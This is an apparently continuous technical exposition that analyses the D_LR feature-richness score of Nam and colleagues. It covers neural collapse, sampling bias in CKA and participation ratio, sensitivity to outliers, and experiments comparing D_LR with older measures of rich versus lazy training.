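The uneven network has nine feature directions apart from the constant, and its outputs use all of them. One has variance 10 and the other eight have variance 1 each. All the variance lies in the learned function space, so s = 1. The total variance is 18 and the squared variances add up to 108, so R = 18²/108 = 3. The score is 1 − √(3/9) ≈ 0.42.

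The surplus network has 27 directions of variance 1, but its outputs use nine, leaving 18 unused. With s = 1/3 and R = 27, its score is 1 − (1/3)√(27/9) ≈ 0.42, the same as for the other network, which has no unused features.

| Feature directions, apart from the constant | s | R | D_LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of variance 1, all used | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 of variance 10 and 8 of variance 1, all used | 1 | 3 | 0.42 |
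| 27 of variance 1, 9 used | 0.33 | 27 | 0.42 |
| 9 of variance 1, all used, and 211 of variance 0.1, unused | 0.30 | 81.5 | 0.10 |

So the score cannot count features. In the 2025 version, Nam and colleagues explain it as an estimate of how many independent feature directions exist beyond those the outputs need, but this holds only if all the directions are about equally strong. They add that excess features suggest a bottleneck, such as earlier layers that cannot express enough. Anyone who applied this reasoning to the uneven network would look for a bottleneck to explain excess features that the network does not have.

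The two causes can be separated by splitting CKA in another way. Let A = P̂_0 T_c P̂_0 be the part of the centred feature kernel inside the learned function space, and let R_used be the participation ratio of its eigenvalues. Then

CKA = √(R_used/(C − 1)) × √(Tr(A²)/Tr(T_c²)).

Neither factor can exceed 1. The factor with R_used falls below 1 only if the used directions are unequal, and the factor with the traces falls below 1 only if the features also vary outside the learned function space. For the uneven network the factors are 0.58 and 1, and for the surplus network they are 1 and 0.58. Reporting both would require no extra measurements.

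Even the second factor weights unused directions by their squared variance instead of counting them. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes CKA as a comparison of all pairs of principal components (the uncorrelated directions of each representation), weighted by the product of the variance each explains. Directions with little variance therefore have little effect on the score. For example, nine used directions of variance 1 and 500 unused ones of variance 0.01 give a score of about 0.003, although the unused ones hold more than a third of the total variance.

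This weighting has some justification, because strong features shape what a last layer learns, and training may end before the very weak ones are used. But a researcher cannot tell from D_LR whether training has removed the surplus features or only made them weaker than the rest.

### The threshold of 0.1

In the 2024 version, Nam and colleagues used a score of 0.1 to separate the minimum feature regime from the extended one. They acknowledged that this cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because it agreed well with their judgements from the plots.

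A network can score above the 0.9 cut-off and still have some unused features. If m directions are equally strong and the outputs use C − 1 of them, CKA is √((C − 1)/m). This stays above 0.9 as long as m is less than (C − 1)/0.81, which is about 23 percent more than the minimum. With ten classes, m can be at most 11, so the network can have up to two unused features that are as strong as the used ones. With 100 classes, it can have up to 23.

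The score can stay low with many more surplus features if they are weaker. With nine used directions of variance 1 and 211 unused directions of variance 0.1, it is still just under 0.1. The unused directions then hold 70 percent of the features' variance, which is hard to reconcile with the name "minimum feature regime". The cut-off also excludes some networks with no unused features. If eight of the nine used directions have variance 1, a variance of only about 2.9 in the ninth pushes the score over 0.1.

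High scores are also hard to compare across tasks. Suppose a layer of 512 units has 512 equally strong directions, and the outputs use only the C − 1 they need. The score is 0.87 with ten classes but only 0.56 with 100, because the 100-class network uses more of the layer's directions. A 100-class network that scores 0.56 may therefore not have reduced its directions at all, while a ten-class network with the same score has reduced them considerably.

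In the ICLR version, Nam and colleagues dropped the two named regimes and the formal cut-off. A smaller score now means richer training, although one figure caption still describes a group of networks with scores below 0.1 as rich. A continuous scale seems better, because very different sets of features can give the same score.

### Why the curves accompany the score

Without a cut-off, a reader needs another way to judge whether a score is small. Nam and colleagues give this as one reason for plotting the eigenvalues and cumulative utilization next to the score. Together, these curves help explain why a network does not score 0.

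The uneven and surplus networks would look quite different in these plots. If the constant is the strongest eigenfunction, the uneven network has one eigenvalue well above the next eight, followed by a drop after the tenth, and its cumulative utilization reaches 1 at k = 10. The surplus network's eigenvalues stay level until the 28th, so its utilization curve is less informative before that point. (The plots include the constant, which the score leaves out, so the minimum for ten classes is ten in the plots and nine in the formula.)

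The same check works on published results. Nam and colleagues report a score of 0.074 for VGG16, an older image classifier, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A network with about 115 equally strong features, 99 of them used, would get that score. The effective dimension, computed as the exponential of the entropy, was 95.8 for the eigenvalues and 99.4 for the utilizations. Sixteen strong surplus features would probably have pushed the eigenvalue figure well above 100, so most of the 0.074 seems to come from unequal strength among the features the network uses.

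Nam and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned division modulo a prime number. It first memorized its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. Its score fell from 0.51 before this improvement to 0.11 afterward. Under the 2024 rule, the network would still have narrowly missed the minimum feature regime, but the curves show a clear change in how it used its features. The ICLR version treats the fall as a transition from lazy to rich training.

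## How the score relates to neural collapse

When a classifier fits its training images perfectly, T_MP describes a state that researchers had already observed in trained networks. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this state neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets and continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly.

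### The four conditions

Let μ_i be the average feature vector of the training images in class i, and μ_G the average over all training images. As training continued, Papyan and colleagues saw the networks approach four conditions:

- NC1: all training images of a class have the same features, so each class is a single point, μ_i.
- NC2: the centred class means μ_i − μ_G are equally long, and the angle between any two of them has cosine −1/(C − 1).
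- NC3: the last layer's weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means.
- NC4: the network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

The angle in NC2 is the widest that C vectors can all make with one another. For three classes, subtracting the average (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) from the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔), the corners of an equilateral triangle. Seen from its centre, the corners are 120 degrees apart, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −½.

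```
           class 1
              ●
              |
              |
              |
              +
          /       \
       ●             ●
    class 2       class 3
```

Four classes form a regular tetrahedron. In general, C classes need C − 1 dimensions, the same C − 1 that appears in the formula for D_LR.

NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer minimizes the squared error. Papyan and colleagues show that, under NC1, the best weight matrix is the pseudoinverse of the matrix Z whose columns are the centred class means. NC2 makes the nonzero singular values of Z equal, so the pseudoinverse is a multiple of the transpose, and the weight vectors are multiples of the centred class means. Because those means are equally long, the class with the nearest mean then gets the highest score. Deriving NC1 and NC2 is therefore enough to connect T_MP with collapse.

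### From T_MP to collapse

Nam and colleagues show that T = T_MP leads to collapse under three assumptions: the classes are equally common, the network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and all averages run over the training set. Considering pairs of images makes the argument short.

Each output f̂_i equals 1 on a proportion 1/C of the images, so its mean square is 1/C. The outputs are also orthogonal, because no image belongs to two classes. The projection onto the learned function space is therefore

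P̂[u](x′) = C Σ_i f̂_i(x′) ⟨f̂_i|u⟩.

Both T and T_MP average u over the training images, with weights that depend on the pair (x, x′). The training set is finite, so if the two operators agree on every function, their weights must agree for every pair:

Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′) = a_1 + C a_2 if x and x′ have the same class, and a_1 if they don't.

NC1 follows at once. For two images of the same class,

|Φ(x) − Φ(x′)|² = Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x) + Φ(x′)ᵀΦ(x′) − 2Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′) = 0,

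because all three inner products equal a_1 + C a_2. (The proposition that Nam and colleagues state is slightly weaker. It rules out variation within a class only along the directions that separate the class means.)

For NC2, write δ_ij for 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Every image now sits at its class mean, so μ_iᵀμ_j = a_1 + C a_2 δ_ij. Averaging over i gives μ_Gᵀμ_j = a_1 + a_2, and averaging over j as well gives μ_Gᵀμ_G = a_1 + a_2. Hence

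(μ_i − μ_G)ᵀ(μ_j − μ_G) = a_2(C δ_ij − 1).

Every centred class mean has squared length a_2(C − 1), and any two different means have inner product −a_2, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/(C − 1), as NC2 requires. These values don't depend on a_1, the strength of the constant direction.

The assumption about the outputs matters because it makes every function in the learned function space constant on each class. Without it, the score can be 0 even when there is no collapse. Suppose the features in the coin example were x_1, x_2 and x_3 with equal strength, and the network had three outputs equal to those features. The score would be 0 whatever the labels were. The proof also works for outputs other than 0 and 1, as long as the network gives every image in a class the same list of outputs and the C lists are linearly independent.

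The mean square is 1/C because the classes are equal in size. If the sizes differ and class i makes up a share π_i of the images, the inner product within that class becomes a_1 + a_2/π_i. Each class still shrinks to a point, but the points are no longer evenly spaced. With three classes and shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, the points form a triangle with squared side lengths 6a_2, 6a_2 and 8a_2.

The average is over the training set, so the conclusion applies only to training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to test images.

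### From collapse to a score of zero

When NC1 and NC2 hold, the inner product of the centred features of an image x in class i and an image x′ in class j is b(C δ_ij − 1) for some positive b. The projection onto functions that are constant on each class and have mean zero has weights C δ_ij − 1, so T_c is b times this projection. If the network's outputs use all C − 1 directions, M_c is also a multiple of this projection, so CKA is 1 and D_LR is 0. NC3 ensures that the outputs use all these directions, because the centred class means contain C − 1 independent vectors.

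This direction of the proof doesn't depend on the outputs being 0 and 1, so it covers networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which Papyan and colleagues used in their experiments.

However, collapse doesn't imply that T itself equals T_MP. The constant is an eigenfunction of T_MP, which requires μ_G to be orthogonal to every centred class mean. Collapse doesn't require this, but centring removes the difference from the score.

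Near collapse, the closed form of D_LR shows how the score relates to neural collapse. If the outputs are constant on each class and use all C − 1 directions, the features' variance inside the learned function space is the between-class variance, and the rest is within-class variance. A common measure of NC1 is the ratio r of within-class to between-class variance, so s = 1/(1 + r). In the earlier example of nine used directions of variance 1 and 500 unused ones of variance 0.01, r is 5/9, so the classes are still widely spread, but the score is only about 0.003. A very small score therefore may not mean that the network is close to collapse, although a score of exactly 0 implies collapse under the assumptions above.

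### What the score adds

The measures of collapse compare the features with the labels, whereas D_LR compares them with the network's outputs. If a network mistakes a test image of a 3 for an 8, the image's features probably lie among those of the 8s. With the true labels, this counts as spread within the class of 3s, but it need not raise D_LR, because the output has changed along with the features.

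D_LR can also be computed at any point in training, but so can the measures of Papyan and colleagues, who tracked them from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set). They focused mainly on what happens after the training error reaches zero. Nam and colleagues found that the score of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was already below 0.1 after five of its 200 epochs, and that test accuracy kept improving considerably after that.

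The score differs most from the usual neural collapse conditions when the task is regression. The ResNet18 that output a handwritten digit as one number needed only one feature besides the constant. If the output is exactly the digit, the centred part of T_MP has a single direction, and all the features lie on a line. Each digit is still a single point, so NC1 holds. But the points are evenly spaced along the line, so any two digits lie in either the same direction or opposite directions from the middle, at distances ranging from 0.5 to 4.5 steps, and NC2 fails completely even though D_LR is 0. If the target were a continuous quantity such as a price, there would be no classes, and even NC1 would have no obvious meaning.

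Nam and colleagues present this extension to regression as an advantage of their approach, but work by Andriopoulos and colleagues also generalizes collapse to regression with several outputs. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) cite that work in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) is a more recent example of research on the subject.

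### When collapse provably occurs

T_MP is a more convincing ideal if training leads to it. Most of the early proofs of collapse used the unconstrained features model, which treats the last-layer features as free variables and leaves out the images and the layers that compute the features. Collapse is optimal in this model, but a real network's features can't vary freely.

Jacot and colleagues proved that gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, produces NC1 in a class of complete networks. These networks have smooth nonlinearities, at least as many units in the first layer as there are training images, and at least two linear layers at the end.

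The small linear network with weights a and b shows why weight decay helps. Without it, a² − b² stays constant, so a lazy network can keep a = 10 and b = 0.1 forever. Weight decay makes a² − b² shrink exponentially, until the two weights are about equal in size. Weight decay likewise balances each linear layer against the next in the larger network. Once the network fits the labels, its outputs barely differ within a class, so any remaining differences between the features lie in directions that the last layer maps to almost zero. When the layers are balanced, the second-to-last layer produces almost no output in those directions.

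The proof of NC2 needs further conditions, such as weights close to a global minimum of the loss, and it relies on many linear layers. If the strongest direction of the combined linear layers is 16 times as strong as the weakest, balancing spreads this ratio evenly over the layers, so the ratio in the last layer is 4 with two layers and 2 with four. In experiments with one to six linear layers on top of a ResNet20, NC2 improved with more layers, while NC1 changed little. A standard ResNet18 has only one linear layer at the end, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

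Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, studied architectures closer to those in use. In these networks, each block adds a correction to its input, and a step called LayerNorm rescales the result. They proved that, with weight decay, every global optimum is approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. This is because, as depth grows, the problem approaches one in which the features have a fixed length and only the last layer's weights are penalized, and the best solution to that problem is collapse. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds a global optimum. It also doesn't apply directly to ResNet18, which uses a different kind of normalization and is not especially deep.

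According to *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on active learning, Hong and Ling showed that collapse in shallow networks depends on the architecture and on the balance of signal and noise in the data, and that these networks can collapse yet generalize poorly when the signal is weak.

### Whether collapse is the lowest-rank solution

In deep networks without such residual blocks, collapse may not be the best solution. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, again treat the features as free variables, but place them before several nonlinear layers with weight decay. With at least four such layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, they found a solution with a lower loss than collapse. Weight decay penalizes carrying ten directions through every layer, and their solution carries fewer.

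In the ten-class case, each class is labeled with a different one of the ten pairs that can be formed from the numbers 1 to 5, and ten features are labeled the same way. Before the last nonlinearity, a feature has the value 1 for a class whose pair shares no number with its own, 0 if the pairs share one number, and −1 if they are identical. These ten features span only five dimensions. The nonlinearity replaces −1 with 0, which makes all ten features linearly independent, so the last layer can tell the ten classes apart.

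NC1 holds in this solution, and Súkeník and colleagues proved that it holds at every optimum of their model. NC2 fails, because the features are not equally strong in all directions. Apart from the constant, four directions have strength 4 and five have strength 1, in suitable units. All nine are in use, so s = 1, and

D_LR = 1 − √(21²/(9 × 69)) ≈ 0.16.

The 2024 rule would place this network in the extended feature regime, even though it has no surplus features in its last layer and fewer directions than a collapsed network in the layers before it. A stronger low-rank bias in the network as a whole can therefore produce a score above 0. T_MP is the smallest set of features for the last layer alone, and the equal strengths it requires may not suit the rest of the network.

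Collapse is still common in practice. In Súkeník and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent found very low-rank solutions when weight decay and the learning rate were high or the layers were narrow. With weak weight decay, a low learning rate or wide layers, it found higher-rank solutions, which were often collapsed. Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the negative result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. They argue that collapse is common because collapsed solutions are more prevalent in the loss landscape than the alternatives, even where a better solution exists. If so, stronger weight decay could raise D_LR in a deep network without residual blocks by moving it from a collapsed solution to a lower-rank one.

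## Estimating the measures from data, and the weaknesses of CKA

All the measures average over the input distribution q, which nobody can observe, so researchers estimate the eigenvalues, the overlaps and D_LR from a few thousand images. Sampling adds errors to these estimates, and D_LR also has some of the faults that critics have found in CKA.

### From activations to curves

The procedure that Nam and colleagues use for the quality and utilization curves has five steps:

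1. Run n training images through the network, with n larger than the number of features p, and record the features as a matrix F with p rows and n columns.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition F/√n = USVᵀ. The k-th column u_k of U is a direction in feature space, and the squared singular value s_k² estimates the eigenvalue ρ_k.
3. Evaluate the eigenfunctions on the test images, using e_k(x) ≈ u_kᵀΦ(x)/s_k.
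4. Orthogonalize these functions on the test images, starting with the strongest.
5. Take their inner products with the correct outputs or the network's outputs, square them and add them up.

The formula in the third step is known as the Nyström method. (The printed algorithm leaves out the division by √n. This makes the eigenvalues n times too large, but the plots show only their ratios, and the overlaps are normalized.)

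The fourth step is necessary because the estimated eigenfunctions are orthogonal only on the images used to estimate them. On test images, the weaker ones overlap with the stronger ones, so the sum counts some parts of the target more than once. When Nam and colleagues skipped this step for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, both curves rose above 1. The step uses QR decomposition to remove from each function whatever the stronger ones already cover and rescale the rest. The first k functions still span the same space, so the cumulative curves keep their meaning.

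The outputs need the same treatment, although the printed formula assumes that they are already orthogonal, which is true of the correct answers but not always of a network's outputs. Suppose a network has two outputs, u_1 and u_1 + 0.1u_2, where u_1 and u_2 are the first two eigenfunctions. The outputs span both eigenfunctions, so each eigenfunction should have a utilization of ½. Only rescaling the outputs to mean square 1 and adding up the squared inner products gives utilizations of 0.995 and 0.005 instead.

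These computations are fast. The decomposition needs roughly np² multiplications, or 2.6 billion for 10,000 images and 512 features. Nam and colleagues computed the curves for all their experiments on a laptop in a few minutes, and the scores in less than one. They estimate that D_LR takes on the order of npC steps for C classes, but this leaves out computing the size of the feature kernel in the denominator of CKA, which takes about np² steps. With 512 features and ten classes, that is about 50 times as many steps, but still fast.

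Memory can be a bigger problem than time. The table of similarities between all pairs of 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries. The p × p covariance matrix gives the same traces and has only 262,144 entries for 512 features. For layers too wide for this matrix to fit in memory, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes an estimator of CKA that needs only one small batch of images at a time.

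### How accurate the curves are

Nam and colleagues tested the Nyström method on features with known eigenfunctions. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 independent Gaussian features, where the k-th feature had variance k^(−α), and tried several values of α. The estimated eigenvalues were accurate except for the smallest ones. The individual eigenfunctions were accurate only if their eigenvalues were large compared with the median eigenvalue. The space spanned by the first k eigenfunctions was easier to estimate, and its error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.25 for every k.

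Individual eigenfunctions are harder to estimate because neighboring features can have nearly equal variances. If α is 1, the 500th and 501st features have variances of 1/500 and 1/501, which differ by 0.2 percent. A variance estimated from 10,000 Gaussian samples has a standard error of about 1.4 percent, which is too large to tell which feature is stronger, so the method returns an arbitrary mixture of the two. As with exactly equal eigenvalues, this mixing barely affects a cumulative curve, so Nam and colleagues plot quality and utilization cumulatively.

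The Gaussian test is easier than real use, however, because its samples don't influence the features, whereas training adapts a network's features to the training images. Near neural collapse, the features of the training images hardly vary within a class, while those of new images may vary much more. Eigenvalues estimated from the training images are then too small in the weak directions, and using more training images doesn't help. Images that weren't used in training would give a less biased estimate of the eigenvalues over q.

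Another error affects the right-hand end of the curves. On n test images, a function is a list of n numbers, so n independent features can reproduce any labels, as they did for the three coin inputs. Nam and colleagues saw this in the inner layers of ResNet18, which have up to 65,536 features. With 10,000 test images, both curves reached 1 at k = 10,000, regardless of what the features could express.

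The problem doesn't vanish once there are more images than features. Orthogonalizing on the test images and projecting the labels amounts to fitting a new last layer to the test labels, and a fit with k free weights explains a share k/n of pure noise. If the true cumulative quality is Q, the measured value is therefore about

Q + (1 − Q) k/n.

With 10,000 test images, the 512 features of a ResNet18 would appear to have a total quality of 0.05 even if they were all useless, and the 4,096 features of VGG16 would appear to have 0.41. The early part of the curve is much more reliable, since the error at k = 100 is at most 0.01. One can also solve the formula for Q and plot the corrected value.

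### Too few images

Effective dimension has a sampling error in the opposite direction: small samples make it too low. The participation ratio shows why. Let K_ij be the inner product of the centred features of images i and j. The sum of the squared eigenvalues, Σ_k λ_k², is estimated from the sample as

(1/n²) Σ_ij K_ij².

For two different images, the average of K_ij² is the true value of Σ_k λ_k². But n of the n² terms pair an image with itself. In those terms K_ii is the squared length of the image's feature vector, which averages V, the total variance. If the vectors have similar lengths, these terms add about V²/n to the estimate. Dividing by V² gives

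1/R_estimated ≈ 1/R + 1/n.

A rich ten-class network has an R of about 9, and estimating it from 1,000 images gives 8.9, so the error hardly matters. But for a layer with 512 equally strong directions, 512 images give an estimate of 256. The exponential of the entropy is less sensitive to the number of images. For p Gaussian features of equal strength and n images, with n at least p, random matrix theory gives an estimate of about p·exp(−p/2n), which is 311 when p and n are both 512.

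The self-pairs also cause a known bias in CKA. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared unrelated matrices of independent random numbers. Both matrices had 1,024 samples, but one had 1,024 features and the other had between 10 and 250,000. An approximation they quote gives a CKA of about 0.07 with 10 features, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000. Their measured values also rose steeply with the number of features.

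The bias can mislead people who work with real data. Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of a ResNet18 with brain scans of three people viewing 720 images. When they shuffled the scans to break the match with the images, CKA fell only slightly. A debiased version, which leaves out the self-pairs and adjusts the centring accordingly, fell to about zero, and it also stayed near zero for the random matrices.

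This bias carries over to D_LR and makes lazy networks look richer than they are. For example, a ten-class network might have 512 equally strong Gaussian directions, with outputs that use only nine of them. In a small sample, the other 503 directions correlate with the outputs by chance, which raises the numerator of CKA by a factor of about 1 + p/n. The self-pairs raise the denominator by only the square root of that factor, so CKA is too large by a factor of about √(1 + p/n).

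| Images | Participation ratio | Exponential of entropy | D_LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 48 | 0.56 |
| 512 | 256 | 311 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 487 | 499 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 512 | 512 | 0.87 |

Nam and colleagues advise using more images than features. That is enough to tell this network from a rich one, but not to compare two lazy networks of different widths, because the wider one's estimate is more biased. Using 10,000 images for a layer of ordinary width nearly removes the problem. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that CKA values between image models were stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images, each with ten images per class.

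With fewer images, one can leave out the self-pairs. This also corrects the participation ratio, but not the entropy, which isn't a sum over pairs of images. Another useful check is to assign the outputs to the wrong images at random. Any CKA that remains is due to chance.

### The definition and the practical recipe

The paper by Nam and colleagues contains two formulas for D_LR, which can give quite different scores. The definition compares the feature kernel with a projection onto the span of the outputs, which gives every direction of the learned function space the same weight. The practical recipe in the appendix compares the feature kernel with the outputs' own kernel, f̂(x)ᵀf̂(x′), which gives more weight to directions in which the outputs vary more.

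Suppose the centred features and outputs have the same uncorrelated directions, with variances λ_k for the features and g_k for the outputs. The recipe then gives

CKA = Σ_k λ_k g_k / √(Σ_k λ_k² · Σ_k g_k²),

and the definition replaces every g_k above zero with 1. The two are sure to agree when the outputs vary equally in all the directions they span. This is the case for a network that reproduces the labels of equally common classes perfectly. It is also the case for a network with a single output, so the scores worked out for the coin example stand.

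The recipe and the definition can give very different scores, as the earlier example of the uneven network shows. That network has nine feature directions, one with variance 10 and eight with variance 1. If the last layer copies these to the outputs unchanged, g_k equals λ_k, so the recipe gives 0 while the definition gives 0.42. The recipe can also give the higher score. If the features have 27 directions of variance 1 and the outputs use nine of them, with output variance 10 along one and 1 along each of the other eight, the definition again gives 0.42 but the recipe gives 0.67.

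In effect, the recipe tests whether the last layer does anything besides rotate and rescale its input. This fits one of the intuitions behind the score, that the earlier layers of a rich network leave the last layer little to do. The recipe also penalizes targets of unequal size less. The small linear network that learned a target of size 2 in one direction and 1 in the other scored 0.05 under the definition, despite perfectly rich training, and scores 0.02 under the recipe. But the recipe drops the requirement of equal strength, so a score of 0 no longer means that T has the form of T_MP.

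The choice probably matters little for most of the published results, since the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly. It could matter for an untrained network, one early in training, or test images that the network often gets wrong. Anyone reproducing the published scores should start from the public code, PrEF, instead of the definition, and anyone reporting new scores should state which formula they used.

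### A few distant images

CKA is sensitive to outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of features with a copy in which some of the points had moved a distance c in one direction. They proved that as c grows, CKA approaches a limit that can be written as g√R, where R is the participation ratio of the original features and g is the share of their variance that separates the moved points from the others. If one typical point out of 10,000 moves, g is about 0.0001, so with R = 100 the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points are the same in both sets.

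Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA between the points before and after the move soon fell below 0.2, although each cube kept its shape and the two remained separate. They then took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in a nine-layer image classifier, and moved those of a whole class in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA fell to almost zero, while the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered activations with more than 90 percent accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image had the same effect, but only at a much greater distance.

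*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports the same weakness in a different type of network, a vision transformer, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. CKA dropped to near zero as the perturbation of 2 percent of the points grew, even though the other points were unchanged.

The effect of outliers on D_LR depends on whether the last layer uses the direction in which they lie. Suppose it doesn't, in an ideal ten-class network with nine directions of variance 1, evaluated on 10,000 images. A single image has to lie about 40 times as far out as a typical one to raise D_LR from 0 to 0.1. If 200 images move together, about three times the typical distance is enough. A small group of unusual images can therefore make a rich network look lazier without changing its outputs.

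If the last layer does use the direction, the outputs of the distant image change along with its features. Under the recipe, that one image can then dominate both kernels, making them nearly identical, so the score approaches 0 even for a very lazy network. Under the definition, the score approaches 1 − 1/√9 ≈ 0.67 for any ten-class network, rich or lazy, because the projection still gives the other eight directions full weight. There is some evidence that a few images can dominate in practice. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that a few dominant images had caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks.

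One can easily check for this fault by removing the one percent of images with the longest centred feature vectors and recomputing the score. If the score changes much, it depended on those few images.

### Changing the score without changing the network's outputs

Davari and colleagues also showed that one can choose the CKA between layers almost at will. They took a classifier with 85.9 percent accuracy and trained it further to match a chosen table of CKA values between its layers while preserving its outputs. They could make all the layers look alike by CKA, or all different, and accuracy stayed above 85 percent. They also produced a table that resembled a Christmas tree. In the network whose layers all looked alike, they found that training had moved the features of part of one class away from the rest, much as in their theorem.

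D_LR can be changed without any training. Adding a strong feature that the last layer ignores can raise the score arbitrarily close to 1. Adding a final linear layer that passes a lazy network's outputs through unchanged lowers it. The old outputs become the last-layer features, so the recipe gives exactly 0, and the definition gives 0 if the outputs are equally strong in all their directions. The network still computes the same function from the same weights.

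Nobody is likely to add such a layer by accident, but a network that ends in several linear layers may get a low score because those layers have discarded the surplus features, even though all the earlier layers are lazy. So D_LR is best suited to comparing networks that share an architecture. It would also make a poor training objective, because a network could improve its score without learning different features in its earlier layers.

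### Weak directions

CKA largely ignores directions with little variance, as the closed form of D_LR suggests. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured how much change CKA can miss as a result. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the lowest variance. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

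By this standard, CKA did not detect the removal of components until 97 percent of them were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis detected the removal when about 55 percent of the components were gone and accuracy was still 75 percent. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, detected it when about 85 percent were gone and accuracy was 70 percent.

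CKA did better in other tests. In one, Ding and colleagues compared layers at different depths of BERT networks trained from different starting weights, and checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy on the sentiment task. The rank correlation was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for the weighted canonical correlation. In the test with deleted components, it was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for the weighted canonical correlation. So CKA is weak on the deletion test, which is the one that matters for counting features, but it isn't a worse measure in general.

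D_LR fully shares this fault for surplus features. The definition partly protects against it for features that the outputs use, because T_MP gives every used direction full weight. If one of nine used directions shrinks from variance 1 to 0.01, the score rises from 0 to 0.056. But under the recipe, the score stays at 0 if the corresponding output shrinks as well.

Ding and colleagues attribute the difference between the measures to how they treat singular values, the square roots of the variances. Procrustes compares the singular values themselves, whereas CKA multiplies their squares, so the largest ones dominate. One could build a version of D_LR on the Procrustes distance between the features and the ideal set. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this version equals 1 − √s when the used directions are equally strong, where s is the share of the variance that lies in the learned function space.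 For the network with nine used directions of variance 1 and 500 unused ones of variance 0.01, it is 0.20, while D_LR is 0.003. However, it would also respond to a long tail of tiny directions that may not affect what the last layer learns.

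## Whether the score tracks rich training

The argument for using D_LR as a measure of rich training is that rich training leaves a network with few strong features and that D_LR is low for such a network. A low score should therefore indicate rich training.

The first premise comes from deep linear networks, and it sometimes fails for practical networks. A four-layer fully connected network scored 0.48 after training all its layers on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet18 scored 0.026. Nam and colleagues suspect that the early layers of the fully connected network could not build the few features it needed, so its last layer used more features. The second premise is only roughly true, since unequal feature strengths raise the score and a long tail of weak features barely affects it.

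Even if both premises were exactly true, the conclusion would not follow, because a network could end up with few strong features without rich training. The argument needs a third premise, that lazy training rarely produces such a network. Whether that premise holds depends on the features the network started with.

### Training that only shrinks the weights

Nam and colleagues compared D_LR with three older measures, for all of which a lower value counts as richer:

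- S_init is the CKA between the last-layer feature kernel before training and the one after it. It starts at 1.
- The parameter norm is the sum of the squares of all the weights.
- NC1 is Tr(Σ_b†Σ_W), where Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes and Σ_b is the covariance of the class means. The dagger stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and ignores the others.

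Both experiments used a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits. In the first, the learning rate was negligible and weight decay was strong, so the network's weights did little except shrink for 200 epochs. In the second, Nam and colleagues divided the targets by a constant α and trained on 1,000 images. A larger α should make training lazier.

| | Untrained | After weight decay | α = 0.2 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
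|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 10.0% | 10.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 9.85% | 10.0% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| D_LR | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| S_init | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Parameter norm | 3,100 | 0.000022 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| NC1 | 120,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 23,000 | 3,200 | 810 |
| Within-class variance, Tr(Σ_W) | 15.6 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

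In the weight-decay experiment, all three older measures fell, as they would if training had been rich, although the network's accuracy was still at chance. Only D_LR rose, and Nam and colleagues conclude that it alone correctly indicates that training was not rich.

 

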